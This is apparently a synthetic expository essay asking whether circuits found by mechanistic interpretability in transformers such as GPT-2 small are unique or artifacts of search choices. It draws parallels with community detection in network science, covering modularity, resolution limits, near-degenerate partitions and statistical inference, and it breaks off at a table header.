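# Are circuits in large models well-defined objects or artifacts of the chosen decomposition?

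## What a circuit is and how researchers find one

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network by working out what its components compute. Researchers usually explain the network in terms of circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that appears to carry out one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers tend to speak of circuits in the singular, as "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit", but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) questions this habit. The doubt arises because researchers find a circuit by running a search with many settings rather than by observing it directly, and it is not obvious how much of the result depends on the network and how much on the settings.

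### The network as a graph

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At the end it assigns a score, or logit, to every token that could come next, which a standard function converts into a probability. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP block, a small network of artificial neurons that transforms the information at each position separately.

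Heads and blocks communicate through a running sum, the residual stream. Each one reads the current sum and adds its own output to it. With $x_i$ for the stream at layer $i$, $a_{i,h}$ for the output of head $h$ and $m_i$ for the output of the MLP block,

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h a_{i,h} + m_i .$$

Components only add to the residual stream, so the input to any component is the original token embedding plus the outputs of all upstream components. Researchers can treat each term of that sum as a separate connection, which gives the computational graph. Its nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and a directed edge from $u$ to $v$ stands for the part of $v$'s input that came from $u$. A head in layer 9 therefore has a direct edge from every component in layer 0.

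Most of the work uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A head reads the stream three times, to form its queries, keys and values (roughly: what to match, what each position offers for matching, and what to copy), and the usual construction gives each reading its own edges. Counting layers from 0, a head in layer $i$ has $1 + 13i$ nodes upstream and so $3(1 + 13i)$ incoming edges. The 144 heads have 31,320 incoming edges in total, the MLP blocks have 1,014 and the final output has 157, which makes 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives 32,923, and the extra 432 matches three internal links for each head. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Each of the 32,491 edges can be kept or dropped,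 so the number of possible subgraphs has 9,781 digits, which is far too many to check one by one.

### The test case: indirect object identification

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. If A is the answer and B is the repeated name, the names in the prompt and its answer follow the order ABBA. Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") changes the order to BABA, which moves the first "John" but keeps the same answer. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time over 100,000 such prompts.

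To find what produces the answer, researchers compare each prompt with a corrupted one that resembles it but lacks the cue. Their methods of corruption differ. Wang and colleagues put in three unrelated names, so Alice and Bob might go to the store and Charlie do the giving. Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, swap in the names from another random example of the same template. The choice affects the result because the "Sally" version still contains "Mary", so an edge that only carries "Mary" forward has the same value on both prompts and comparing them will show no effect.

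### Patching and other ablations

Activation patching, the basic experiment, takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores every activation, does the same with the corrupted prompt, and then repeats the clean run with one edge's value overwritten by its corrupted value. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the effect of an edge $E$ as

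$$\big|\,L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}})\,\big| ,$$

where $L$ is some measure of the output. If "Mary" loses its lead, the edge mattered. Damaging a clean run in this way tests whether the edge is necessary. The opposite experiment restores one clean value in a corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient.

Overwriting a signal with its value on another input is one kind of ablation, usually called resampling or interchange ablation. Zero ablation sets the signal to 0. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over reference prompts. Wang and colleagues compute this average separately for each template of their three-name prompts, which removes what varies between prompts (which name appears) and keeps what is constant (that a name appears).

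Researchers disagree about which ablation to use. Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a signal's usual average as a built-in offset, so zeroing the signal can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) reply in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that mean and interchange ablation leave too much of the original signal in place. On IOI they measured the cosine similarity between clean and replaced edge signals (1 means the same direction) and found 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.996 for interchange, against 0.597 when the replacement came from an unrelated sentence. But high similarity doesn't show that information about the answer survived. The identity of a name may take up a small part of a vector that mostly encodes grammar and position, so a swap could erase every trace of the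 answer and still score 0.996. The two sides also hold circuits to different standards, since interchange ablation shows what a circuit does when the rest of the model supplies a normal background, and zero ablation shows what it does alone.

### Measuring faithfulness

A circuit is faithful to the extent that the model's behaviour stays the same when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Three measures of "the same" are common. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit still ranks the right name first. Logit difference is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full model's distribution $P$ over next tokens with the circuit's distribution $Q$:

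$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

These metrics can disagree. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 2%, while a candidate circuit gives them 20% and 10%. Accuracy is perfect because "Mary" still leads, but the logit difference, which is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, drops from 3.2 to 0.7. The KL divergence also depends on how the circuit distributes the remaining 70%.

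Conmy and colleagues found KL divergence the least flawed of the measures they tried. It applies to any next-token task, and a subgraph cannot score better on it than the full model, whereas a subgraph can reach a larger logit difference than the full model. Yu and colleagues object that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalizes a circuit for changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task, so they use accuracy instead. Hanna and colleagues rescale scores so that they can be compared across tasks. If the model scores $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, a circuit with score $m$ gets $(m - b')/(b - b')$. For example, if the model scores 3.5 on clean prompts and 0.1 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 3.0 gets about 0.85.

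### Four ways to search

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts from the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's signal with its corrupted value, and drops the edge for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau ,$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The test is always against the graph as already pruned, so the fate of an edge depends on which edges went before it. Small losses also add up: a thousand removals that each cost just under $\tau = 0.01$ could leave a divergence of nearly 10. The order in which to try the edges is itself a setting (the default goes from late layers to early ones), and in one of their tasks it affected the result. And because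 every edge needs a fresh run of the model, the method is slow.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed and colleagues, replaces the thousands of runs with an estimate from calculus. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield, for every edge at once, the score

$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}} ,$$

the size of the change in the signal times the local slope of the metric. The researcher then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. The estimate is rough. On a task about completing Python documentation, the scores tracked true patching effects only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overstated them about twofold. EAP still matched circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did, averaged over three tasks. It cannot use KL divergence, though, since on the clean run that divergence sits at its minimum, zero,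 where every slope is zero too.

In EAP-IG, the variant with integrated gradients, Hanna and colleagues address flat slopes in general by averaging the slope at several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs (five in practice). They choose edges by a greedy search, which they found gives more faithful circuits than taking the top $k$ edges. They aim for circuits that keep 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance.

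Learned-mask methods treat the search as an optimisation problem. In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues give every edge a mask value $z$ between 0 and 1 and feed the receiving node the mixture $z \cdot \text{clean} + (1 - z) \cdot \text{corrupted}$. They train all the mask values together by gradient descent, using a loss that keeps the KL divergence low and a second term that pushes towards a target sparsity. After training, they keep the edges whose mask values are above a cut-off, such as 0.5, and remove the rest. They ran this on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, far too many for ACDC.

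DiscoGP, by Yu and colleagues, also learns masks, on the model's weights as well as its edges, but whatever the mask removes becomes zero. Its loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} .$$

The first is low when the circuit gives the same answers as the full model, the second when the rest of the model does no better than guessing, and the third when the circuit has few parts. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) still applies this method, to models that process sound.

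A sheaf is a circuit that must work with everything else set to zero. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes sheaves as self-contained units of edges and weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the zero-ablation requirement but selects only edges. When Yu and colleagues ran ACDC's IOI circuit alone, it picked the right name 51.6% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 100% for DiscoGP's circuit. ACDC had not searched for a circuit that could pass that test, so the result reflects the difference between the two standards more than the quality of either search.

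### Sufficient, necessary, minimal

A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, which is what the faithfulness measures above capture. It is necessary if the behaviour fails when the circuit itself is ablated. Wang and colleagues use a toy case to show how these come apart: two identical pathways run in parallel, and either is enough. (GPT-2 small has something similar on IOI, where backup heads take over when the main ones are knocked out.)

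The toy case can be made exact. Let edges $a$ and $b$ each carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let the output be $\min(1, a + b)$. The methods give different circuits for this tiny network:

- Patching one edge at a time finds no effect for either.
- ACDC drops whichever edge it tries first, since nothing changes, and must then keep the other.
- EAP scores both at zero, because the slope at $a + b = 2$ is flat.
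- EAP-IG with five steps meets a slope of 1 at the first two blends and 0 at the other three, so it scores both at 0.4 and keeps both.
- Edge Pruning has a reason to keep one and no reason to prefer either.
- DiscoGP, with enough weight on completeness, keeps both, since leaving one out would let the remainder do the task.

Three different circuits in this two-edge network each meet some published standard. Either edge alone is sufficient, and no working circuit can be smaller. The pair is the only choice that is both sufficient and necessary. It is also complete by Wang and colleagues' definition, because it still behaves like the full model when one removes the same parts from both. It is minimal by their definition too, which requires only that each part matter after some other set of parts has been removed.

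*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines a "soft circuit" that records how much performance changes when each edge is ablated alone. This removes the need for a threshold to decide which edges are in the circuit. But as with other one-at-a-time tests, both edges in the toy network would get zero.

### Comparing two circuits

The standard comparison is edge overlap, the edges two circuits share divided by the edges in either:

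$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|} .$$

Chen and colleagues report a pair of IOI sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, of which 96 are in both. The union has $1{,}158 + 1{,}289 - 96 = 2{,}351$ edges, so the overlap is 96/2,351, or 4.1%. A difference in size can lower this percentage even when one circuit contains the other. For example, a 100-edge circuit inside a 400-edge circuit has an overlap of only 25%. Bhaskar and colleagues divide by the size of the smaller circuit instead, which would give that nested pair an overlap of 100%.

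Overlap compares the parts of two circuits but doesn't measure whether they share a mechanism, meaning the computation that the parts perform. Two circuits might share a mechanism while having few edges in common. High overlap also doesn't guarantee that a circuit works. Hanna and colleagues found circuits that overlapped well with a reference circuit but were less faithful than others.

### What the analyst decides

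By the time a circuit appears in a paper, someone has settled all of the following.

| Choice | Options in published work |
|---|---|
| Prompts | one IOI template or thirty; 50 examples or 1,000; ABBA, BABA or both |
| Corrupted prompt | three new names; one changed name; names from another example |
| Nodes | heads and MLP blocks; heads split into query, key, value and output; single neurons; a separate node for each token position |
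| Replacement for a removed signal | zero; mean; value on another prompt |
| Metric during the search | KL divergence; logit difference; likelihood of the model's own answer |
| Search procedure | one edge at a time; gradient estimate; learned mask |
| Order or random start | late layers first in ACDC; random sampling in the mask methods |
| Cut-off | $\tau$; top $k$; target sparsity; weights on the loss terms |
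| Clean-up | keep or delete edges that lie on no path from input to output |
| Evaluation | the search prompts or fresh ones; any of the ablations and metrics again; edge level or source level |

The last entry in the table concerns a distinction Makou and colleagues draw between edge-level evaluation, which preserves only the edges the search selected, and source-level evaluation, which preserves every edge leaving any node that has at least one selected edge. Source-level evaluation keeps far more of the model intact. On the other entries, Conmy and colleagues warned from the start that results were very sensitive to hyperparameters and metric.

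### Four meanings of "well-defined"

The question whether circuits are well-defined bundles together at least four others.

1. Does the circuit exist beyond chance? It does if the search finds something in the trained model that it would not find in a null model, a randomised version without the structure of interest, and if random subgraphs of the same size do worse.
2. Is it unique? This is identifiability: the stated criteria, say a given faithfulness at a given size, single out exactly one subgraph.
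3. Do repeated searches return it, with a new random start or a fresh sample of the same kind of prompt?
4. Does it survive a change of description, such as neurons in place of heads, or another ablation, metric or threshold?

A circuit can pass some of these tests and fail others. In the two-edge network, ACDC with a fixed order returns the same edge every time, so it passes the third test, even though the other edge would have done just as well. A network might also contain a single best circuit that a search seldom finds because the search is noisy. The failures also have different implications. If a circuit does no better than chance, there was nothing to find. If it is real but one of several, a researcher who reports it has described one way the model can do the task and may have missed the others. A circuit of heads could also be unique and repeatable but have no counterpart among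 neurons, and it would then be a fact about the network only as described in terms of heads.

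## What network science learned about the uniqueness of communities

Network scientists had the same kind of doubt about communities well before anyone looked for circuits in language models. A community is a group of nodes more densely connected to one another than some baseline predicts, such as a circle of friends or a set of web pages on one topic. Researchers usually want a partition, which puts every node in exactly one community, and they often have only the edges to work from. Different algorithms often give different partitions of the same graph, and network scientists have spent some twenty years working out how much of this variation comes from the graphs and how much from the methods.

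### Modularity and its null model

To choose between partitions one needs a score. The most popular is modularity, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. For a graph with $L$ edges it is

$$Q = \sum_s \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2 \right],$$

where $l_s$ is the number of edges inside community $s$ and $d_s$ is the total degree of its nodes (a node's degree is the number of edges it has). The first term is the share of all edges that fall inside the community, and the second is the share one would expect there by chance.

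"By chance" refers to a particular null model, the configuration model. This is a random graph in which every node keeps its degree but its edges lead anywhere. Imagine cutting every edge in half and rejoining the $2L$ loose ends at random. Each end belongs to community $s$ with probability $d_s/2L$, so both ends of an edge do with probability $(d_s/2L)^2$. By the same reasoning, Fortunato (2007), in *Quality functions in community detection*, derives the number of edges to expect between two separate groups:

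$$\frac{d_1 d_2}{2L}.$$

Merging two groups raises $Q$ exactly when the actual number of edges between them is larger than the expected number. The number of edges inside each group affects this only through the degrees.

A partition that puts the whole graph in one community has a modularity of 0, and no partition can score above 1. Researchers have often taken a value above 0.3 or 0.4 as a sign of real communities.

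### The resolution limit

Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, tested this score on a graph where the right answer is obvious. The graph is a ring of 30 cliques, which are groups in which every node has an edge to every other. Each clique has five nodes, and a single edge, or bridge, connects it to the next clique. Each clique has 10 internal edges, so with the 30 bridges the graph has 330 edges. The degrees in one clique add up to 22, which is twice its 10 internal edges plus one for each of its two bridges.

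With one community per clique, the score is

$$Q_{\text{single}} = 30\left[\frac{10}{330} - \left(\frac{22}{660}\right)^2\right] = 0.876 .$$

If neighbouring cliques merge in pairs, each community has 21 internal edges and a total degree of 44:

$$Q_{\text{pairs}} = 15\left[\frac{21}{330} - \left(\frac{44}{660}\right)^2\right] = 0.888 .$$

So the wrong answer wins. The null model predicts $22^2/660 = 0.73$ edges between two cliques, and neighbours have one, which counts as more than chance. Shortening the ring reverses the result:

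| Cliques in the ring | Edges in total | Expected edges between two cliques | $Q$, one community per clique | $Q$, neighbours in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 220 | 1.10 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| 22 | 242 | 1.00 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| 30 | 330 | 0.73 | 0.876 | 0.888 |

The cliques and their bridges are identical in every row, and only the size of the rest of the graph differs. For $n$ cliques of $m$ nodes, the correct partition has the highest modularity only while $m(m-1) + 2 > n$. This is the resolution limit, the size below which optimising modularity merges plainly separate communities. For two groups with a single edge between them and few others leading out, the limit is roughly $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal edges. Groups with more outside connections can merge at much larger sizes.

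Fortunato describes how the problem can arise as a network grows. Suppose two weakly connected cliques count as separate communities, and their network then joins another, as when two people from different circles of friends meet. The total $L$ rises and the expected number of edges between the cliques falls, so the best partition may now merge them, although neither the cliques nor their surroundings have changed.

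Real networks seem to be affected as well. Fortunato and Barthélemy maximised modularity on five of them, then did the same within each community they found. The gene regulation network of yeast went from 9 communities to 57, and the neural network of the worm *C. elegans* from 4 to 15. Each smaller group still had more internal edges than expected by chance in the full network. But the finer partitions had lower modularity overall (0.677 against 0.740 for yeast), so maximising it across the whole network would not have found them. This shows that a community found by maximising modularity may be a cluster of smaller ones, although it doesn't prove that yeast has 57 communities. The modularity score doesn't indicate when a community can be divided in this way.

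### Changing the resolution

An obvious remedy is to make the size of the communities adjustable. The resolution parameter $\gamma$ multiplies the chance term:

$$Q_\gamma = \sum_s \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \gamma\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2 \right].$$

Ordinary modularity has $\gamma = 1$. On the ring of 30 cliques, merging two neighbours now raises modularity only if $1 > 0.73\gamma$, or $\gamma < 30/22 \approx 1.36$. Any value somewhat above that restores the cliques. But the threshold still depends on the number of cliques, as Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) point out in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*. A ring of 300 would need $\gamma$ above 13.6.

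The remaining question is how to set $\gamma$ when a graph's communities are unknown. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, found no prior principle for choosing it, and *Significant Scales in Community Structure* (2013) still treats the choice as its central question. There may be no right value. Suppose the ring also contains one clique of 24 nodes. To keep two neighbouring five-node cliques apart, $\gamma$ must exceed $2L/22^2$. At any such $\gamma$, the expected number of edges between two nodes of the large clique, each with at least 23 neighbours, is at least $23^2/22^2 = 1.09$. Each pair has only one edge, fewer than expected, so the best partition breaks up the large clique. At lower values of $\gamma$ the small cliques merge, so no value recovers all the cliques, whatever the size of the network.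 Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that modularity with an adjustable resolution can merge small communities and split large ones at the same time.

Traag and colleagues take a different route with the Constant Potts Model, which drops the random graph altogether and compares every pair of nodes with a constant. One maximises

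$$\sum_{ij} (A_{ij} - \gamma)\,\delta(\sigma_i, \sigma_j),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 if not, and $\delta(\sigma_i, \sigma_j)$ is 1 if they are in the same community and 0 if not. Merging two neighbouring five-node cliques gains one edge and brings 25 new pairs of nodes together, at a cost of $\gamma$ each. It pays only if $\gamma < 1/25$. The number of cliques has disappeared from the condition, so any $\gamma$ between 0.04 and 1 finds the cliques in a ring of any length, and leaves the clique of 24 whole too.

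Traag and colleagues call a method resolution-limit-free if its best partition stays the best when some of its communities are analysed alone. Modularity fails this test on the ring, because a merged pair of cliques splits in two when analysed alone. The Constant Potts Model passes, but one still has to choose its parameter $\gamma$. This is a density, and a community must be denser than $\gamma$ inside and sparser than $\gamma$ towards its neighbours. A group of 200 people who each know six of the others has a density of 0.03, so any $\gamma$ high enough to separate the five-node cliques would break that group up.

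### Near-ties

The ring also has no single best partition, even if we accept modularity's definition of a good one. Its 30 cliques can be paired with their neighbors in two ways, and both pairings have the highest modularity, 0.888. The two partitions share no communities. How different they look depends on what we count. Of the edges that lie inside a community in either partition, 91% do so in both, but of the pairs of nodes that either partition puts together, only 29% are together in both.

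The number of partitions grows quickly just below the top score. Leaving one pair unmerged lowers the score by about 0.0008, and 225 partitions have 14 pairs and two single cliques. Leaving two pairs unmerged lowers it by about 0.0016, and 4,200 partitions do that. Altogether there are about 1.86 million ways to divide the ring into single cliques and neighbouring pairs, all scoring between 0.876 and 0.888. Different divisions of one graph with almost equal scores are called near-degenerate partitions.

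*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) extends the ring example to any network of $k$ similar groups with few edges between them. Merging two of the groups lowers $Q$ by at most $2/k^2$, which is 0.005 for 20 groups. The number of ways to merge connected groups is at least $2^{k-1}$ and can be as high as the $k$th Bell number, the number of ways to group $k$ things. For 20 groups, that is between about half a million and 50 trillion. So the more real communities a network has, the harder it is to distinguish the best partition from its rivals.

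The near-ties would matter less if they shared the same main communities and differed only in details. Good and colleagues checked this on the metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis, which has 482 nodes and 1,223 edges. They sampled many high-scoring partitions and measured the average distance between them (the variation of information, which is zero for identical partitions). Then they kept only the largest communities in each partition and merged the rest into one. If the partitions differed mainly in their small communities, this should have removed most of the distance. Keeping the nine largest removed 0.05% of it, and keeping only the two largest still left almost half. In a random graph with the same degrees, keeping the nine largest removed 13%, so by this measure the main communities differed more between partitions of the real network than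 between partitions of a graph with no communities.

Average density within communities varied moderately across the partitions, while the distribution of community sizes varied a great deal. The observed variation also depends on the search algorithm. On the same network, the Louvain method, a fast and popular algorithm, gave partitions whose average density varied less than half as much as those from simulated annealing, a slower random search. Good and colleagues are especially wary of deterministic algorithms, because returning the same partition every time makes the answer look unique even when it isn't.

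On the ring, at least, the near-tied partitions all keep the cliques whole and differ only in how they combine them. When Good and colleagues sampled 997 partitions of a similar ring with 24 cliques, the high-scoring partitions grouped intact cliques, while the low-scoring ones cut many cliques apart. A researcher could therefore recover the cliques by comparing several of the best partitions, even though no single top partition shows them.

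### High scores in random graphs

Random graphs can have high modularity, even though modularity compares a graph with a random one. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, explain why with a graph of 200 nodes in which every pair has a 2% chance of an edge, which gives about 400 edges. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal groups leaves about 8 edges inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that some have far more internal edges by chance, and the best typically has about 36 in each group. That puts 63% of the edges inside communities, for a modularity of about 0.49, well above the usual rule of thumb.

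The null model in the formula gives the right expectation for groups chosen before seeing the edges, but researchers use it to score groups that an algorithm picked because of the edges. Peixoto (2021), in *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, compares this to data dredging, which means trying many hypotheses and reporting the one that worked. He generated random networks of 1,000 nodes with five edges each, and the best partition he shows has 15 communities that look clear. He also made a randomised copy of each of 263 real networks, keeping the degrees the same. Maximising modularity found a similar range of community counts in the copies, and the count for each copy correlated strongly with the count for its original.

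Guimerà and colleagues recommend that researchers always compare a network's modularity with the value for a random graph. This helps show whether the network has any structure, but not whether a particular partition is right. In the ring of 30 cliques, the paired partition is wrong, yet its modularity is 0.888, well above the value of about 0.49 that their approximate formula gives for a random graph with as many nodes and edges.

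### Ground truth and the no-free-lunch result

If the score can't be used to determine which partition is right, researchers can compare partitions with something known independently. The standard choice is metadata, facts about the nodes such as a person's school year. A famous example is the karate club studied by the anthropologist Wayne Zachary, a network of 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers routinely count it as a success when an algorithm recovers these factions.

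Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, object that the factions are only one reasonable way to divide the club. They fitted a stochastic block model, a random graph model in which the chance of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. Its likelihood has two separate peaks, one near the factions and a higher one that divides the club into leaders and followers. When they adjusted the model for differences in degree, the best partition moved closer to the factions, so the second model is better by the usual check. But if Zachary had recorded who the club's officers were instead of who joined which faction, the first model might have scored better on the same network.

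A poor match with metadata can therefore mean that the algorithm failed, which is what researchers mostly assume. It can also mean that the metadata is unrelated to the edges, that the communities and the metadata reflect different aspects of the network, or that there are no communities to find.

Peel and colleagues also prove two theorems. The first is that processes with different true communities can produce the same graph, so one can't identify the true communities from the graph alone. The second, a no-free-lunch theorem, is that every algorithm has the same average accuracy over all possible community detection problems, weighted equally, so an algorithm that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

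The second theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because nobody needs an algorithm that works equally well on all possible problems. Peel and colleagues themselves note that one method can beat another on a restricted class, such as gene networks. In a longer review, *Descriptive vs. Inferential Community Detection in Networks*, Peixoto (2021) replies that the result depends mostly on weighting all problems equally. Nearly all of the problems in that average pair a graph with communities unrelated to its edges, and no method could solve those. Graphs with real structure are rare in the average, but methods can exploit the fact that they allow a shorter description than random graphs do. The first theorem is harder to get around, because a researcher can answer it only by adding assumptions about how the graph formed.

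### Consensus and inference

Network scientists have developed two main responses. Consensus clustering accepts that there are many good partitions and combines them. One collects a large number, counts how often each pair of nodes ends up in the same community, and groups the nodes that usually do. On the ring this works well. Nodes of the same clique are together in both of the top partitions, while nodes of neighbouring cliques are together in only one of the two, so a cut-off above one half returns the 30 cliques. (A cut-off below one half joins the whole ring into a single community, so this method has its own threshold.)

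It works there because the top partitions differ in a balanced way around a common core. Good and colleagues discuss a method of this kind by Sales-Pardo and colleagues, and warn that it needs an unbiased and fairly complete sample, which is hard to get when there are exponentially many partitions. Consensus also can't correct a mistake that all the partitions share. In the karate club, averaging the split into factions with the split into leaders and followers could produce a partition that describes neither.

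The other response is statistical inference, in which researchers specify a model of how communities produce edges and work out which communities are probable given the graph, rather than scoring partitions directly. Peixoto's test for whether inference is necessary is to ask whether the conclusions would change if the network turned out to be completely random. They would if the communities are supposed to explain why the edges are where they are, but they might not if the goal is only to split the network into manageable pieces.

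What keeps this approach from finding communities in noise is a cost for complexity. The most probable partition is also the one that gives the shortest total description of the graph, where the description has to include the partition itself. A simple code shows the effect on the ring of 30 cliques. First state which nodes belong together, then which pairs inside communities have an edge, then which pairs across communities do. The approximate lengths, in bits, are:

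| Partition of the ring | Stating the groups | Stating the edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One community | 0 | 2,140 | 2,140 |
| 15 pairs of cliques | 506 | 828 | 1,334 |
| 30 cliques | 558 | 295 | 853 |

For the cliques, a description that uses the groups is much shorter, because once the groups are known, the internal edges need no further bits. For the random graph with 200 nodes, using the seven groups that arose by chance saves about 390 bits on the edges, but stating the groups takes about 530, so the shortest description under the same code has no communities.

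Peixoto's own models are more elaborate than this, but they rest on the same trade-off. In Peixoto's test on a network with 30 planted communities, modularity found 18 and the inference method found all 30. Inference also gives a probability for every partition instead of choosing one, so when two explanations are good, as in the karate club, it can report both.

Modularity maximisation and statistical inference overlap. *Equivalence between modularity optimization and maximum likelihood methods for community detection* (Newman, 2016) showed that maximising modularity with a suitable $\gamma$ is the same as fitting, by maximum likelihood, a block model in which all communities are statistically alike. On this view, modularity maximisation assumes that model and does badly when communities differ a lot. Maximum likelihood has no penalty for extra groups, though, so the equivalence doesn't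 keep modularity maximisation from fitting noise. The results of inference also depend on which models one considers, as the two block models of the karate club show. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (Pozo Montaño and Taboh, 2026) still finds no agreement on how to classify the methods or frame the problem.

### From communities to circuits

None of these theorems applies to circuits as it stands. A partition puts every node somewhere, and its modularity depends only on where the edges are. A circuit leaves out most of the graph, can share parts with other circuits, and is chosen for its effect on the model's behaviour. The near-ties on the ring can be counted exactly because modularity has a simple formula. Faithfulness has none, since every value comes from running the model. It would be a mistake to conclude from the ring that a language model must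 contain thousands of equally good circuits. (The theorems do apply directly where researchers run community detection on a model's own neurons, for instance with the Leiden algorithm.)

The questions carry over much better. The threshold plays the role of $\gamma$, since it sets how much of the network ends up in the circuit and the network doesn't determine a correct value for it. Choosing between a top-$k$ rule and a fixed cut-off is similar to choosing between modularity and the Constant Potts Model. When edge attribution patching keeps the top $k$ edges, whether an edge is included depends on how many others score higher, much as whether modularity merges two cliques depends on the length of the ring. With a fixed cut-off, inclusion depends only on the edge's own score. Neither rule is obviously right, but under the first, a circuit may lose an edge whose effect hasn't changed.

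Circuits with nearly equal faithfulness are analogous to partitions with nearly equal modularity. If a circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance, we would want to know how many other circuits of the same size recover 86%, and whether they share the most important parts. We can't learn this from a single run. The warning about deterministic algorithms also applies to ACDC with a fixed edge order.

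The null model has two counterparts in circuit research. One is the ablation baseline, which defines what a missing signal looks like, as the configuration model defines what an absence of communities looks like. The other is the random circuit, a subgraph of the same size chosen without a search. Random circuits are a weaker test than they may seem because they correspond to random partitions, which score close to zero even on a graph whose best partition reaches 0.49 by luck. A stricter test is to rerun the entire search on a network without the structure in question, and researchers have begun to build null models for transformers that allow this.

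Circuits worked out by hand play the role of metadata. Syed and colleagues, for example, judged their method by how well its results matched such circuits. By Peel and colleagues' reasoning, a poor match could mean either that the method failed or that it found a different circuit that works equally well.

Circuit researchers have a great advantage over network scientists because they can experiment on the system they study. A network scientist usually has a single graph and can't observe how the karate club would have developed without its instructor. Someone who studies a language model can remove any part, feed in new prompts and measure what happens, so they can test many questions that would stay open for a social network. But experiments don't guarantee a unique answer. In the two-edge network described earlier, no ablation gives a reason to prefer one edge over the other.

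## The view that a behaviour has one real circuit

One view is that each behaviour has a single circuit, which formed during training, before anyone searched for it. On this view, if two searches return different subgraphs, at least one is wrong, and better tools should make the results agree.

### Features, circuits and universality

The view goes back to work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve. The second is that the weights connect features into circuits that people can understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models.

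Olah and colleagues' best example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curves in one orientation. Its function can be read from its incoming weights, which are positive where an earlier detector would find a matching piece of curve and negative where that detector prefers the opposite orientation. They set the weights of a replacement neuron by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original. This would be surprising if the circuit were only a product of the way they looked for it. They also argued that circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

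"Zoom In" had less evidence for universality and described it as anecdotal. Curve detectors and a few other simple features had turned up in several vision models. The paper didn't treat universality as necessary for circuit research, but if it were false, researchers would have to study a few important models one at a time. Universality and uniqueness are separate claims, since every network could have exactly one circuit for a behaviour even if no two networks had the same one.

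### The 26 heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used attention heads as their units instead of features. Their circuit for indirect object identification has 26 heads in seven classes, which do the following in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
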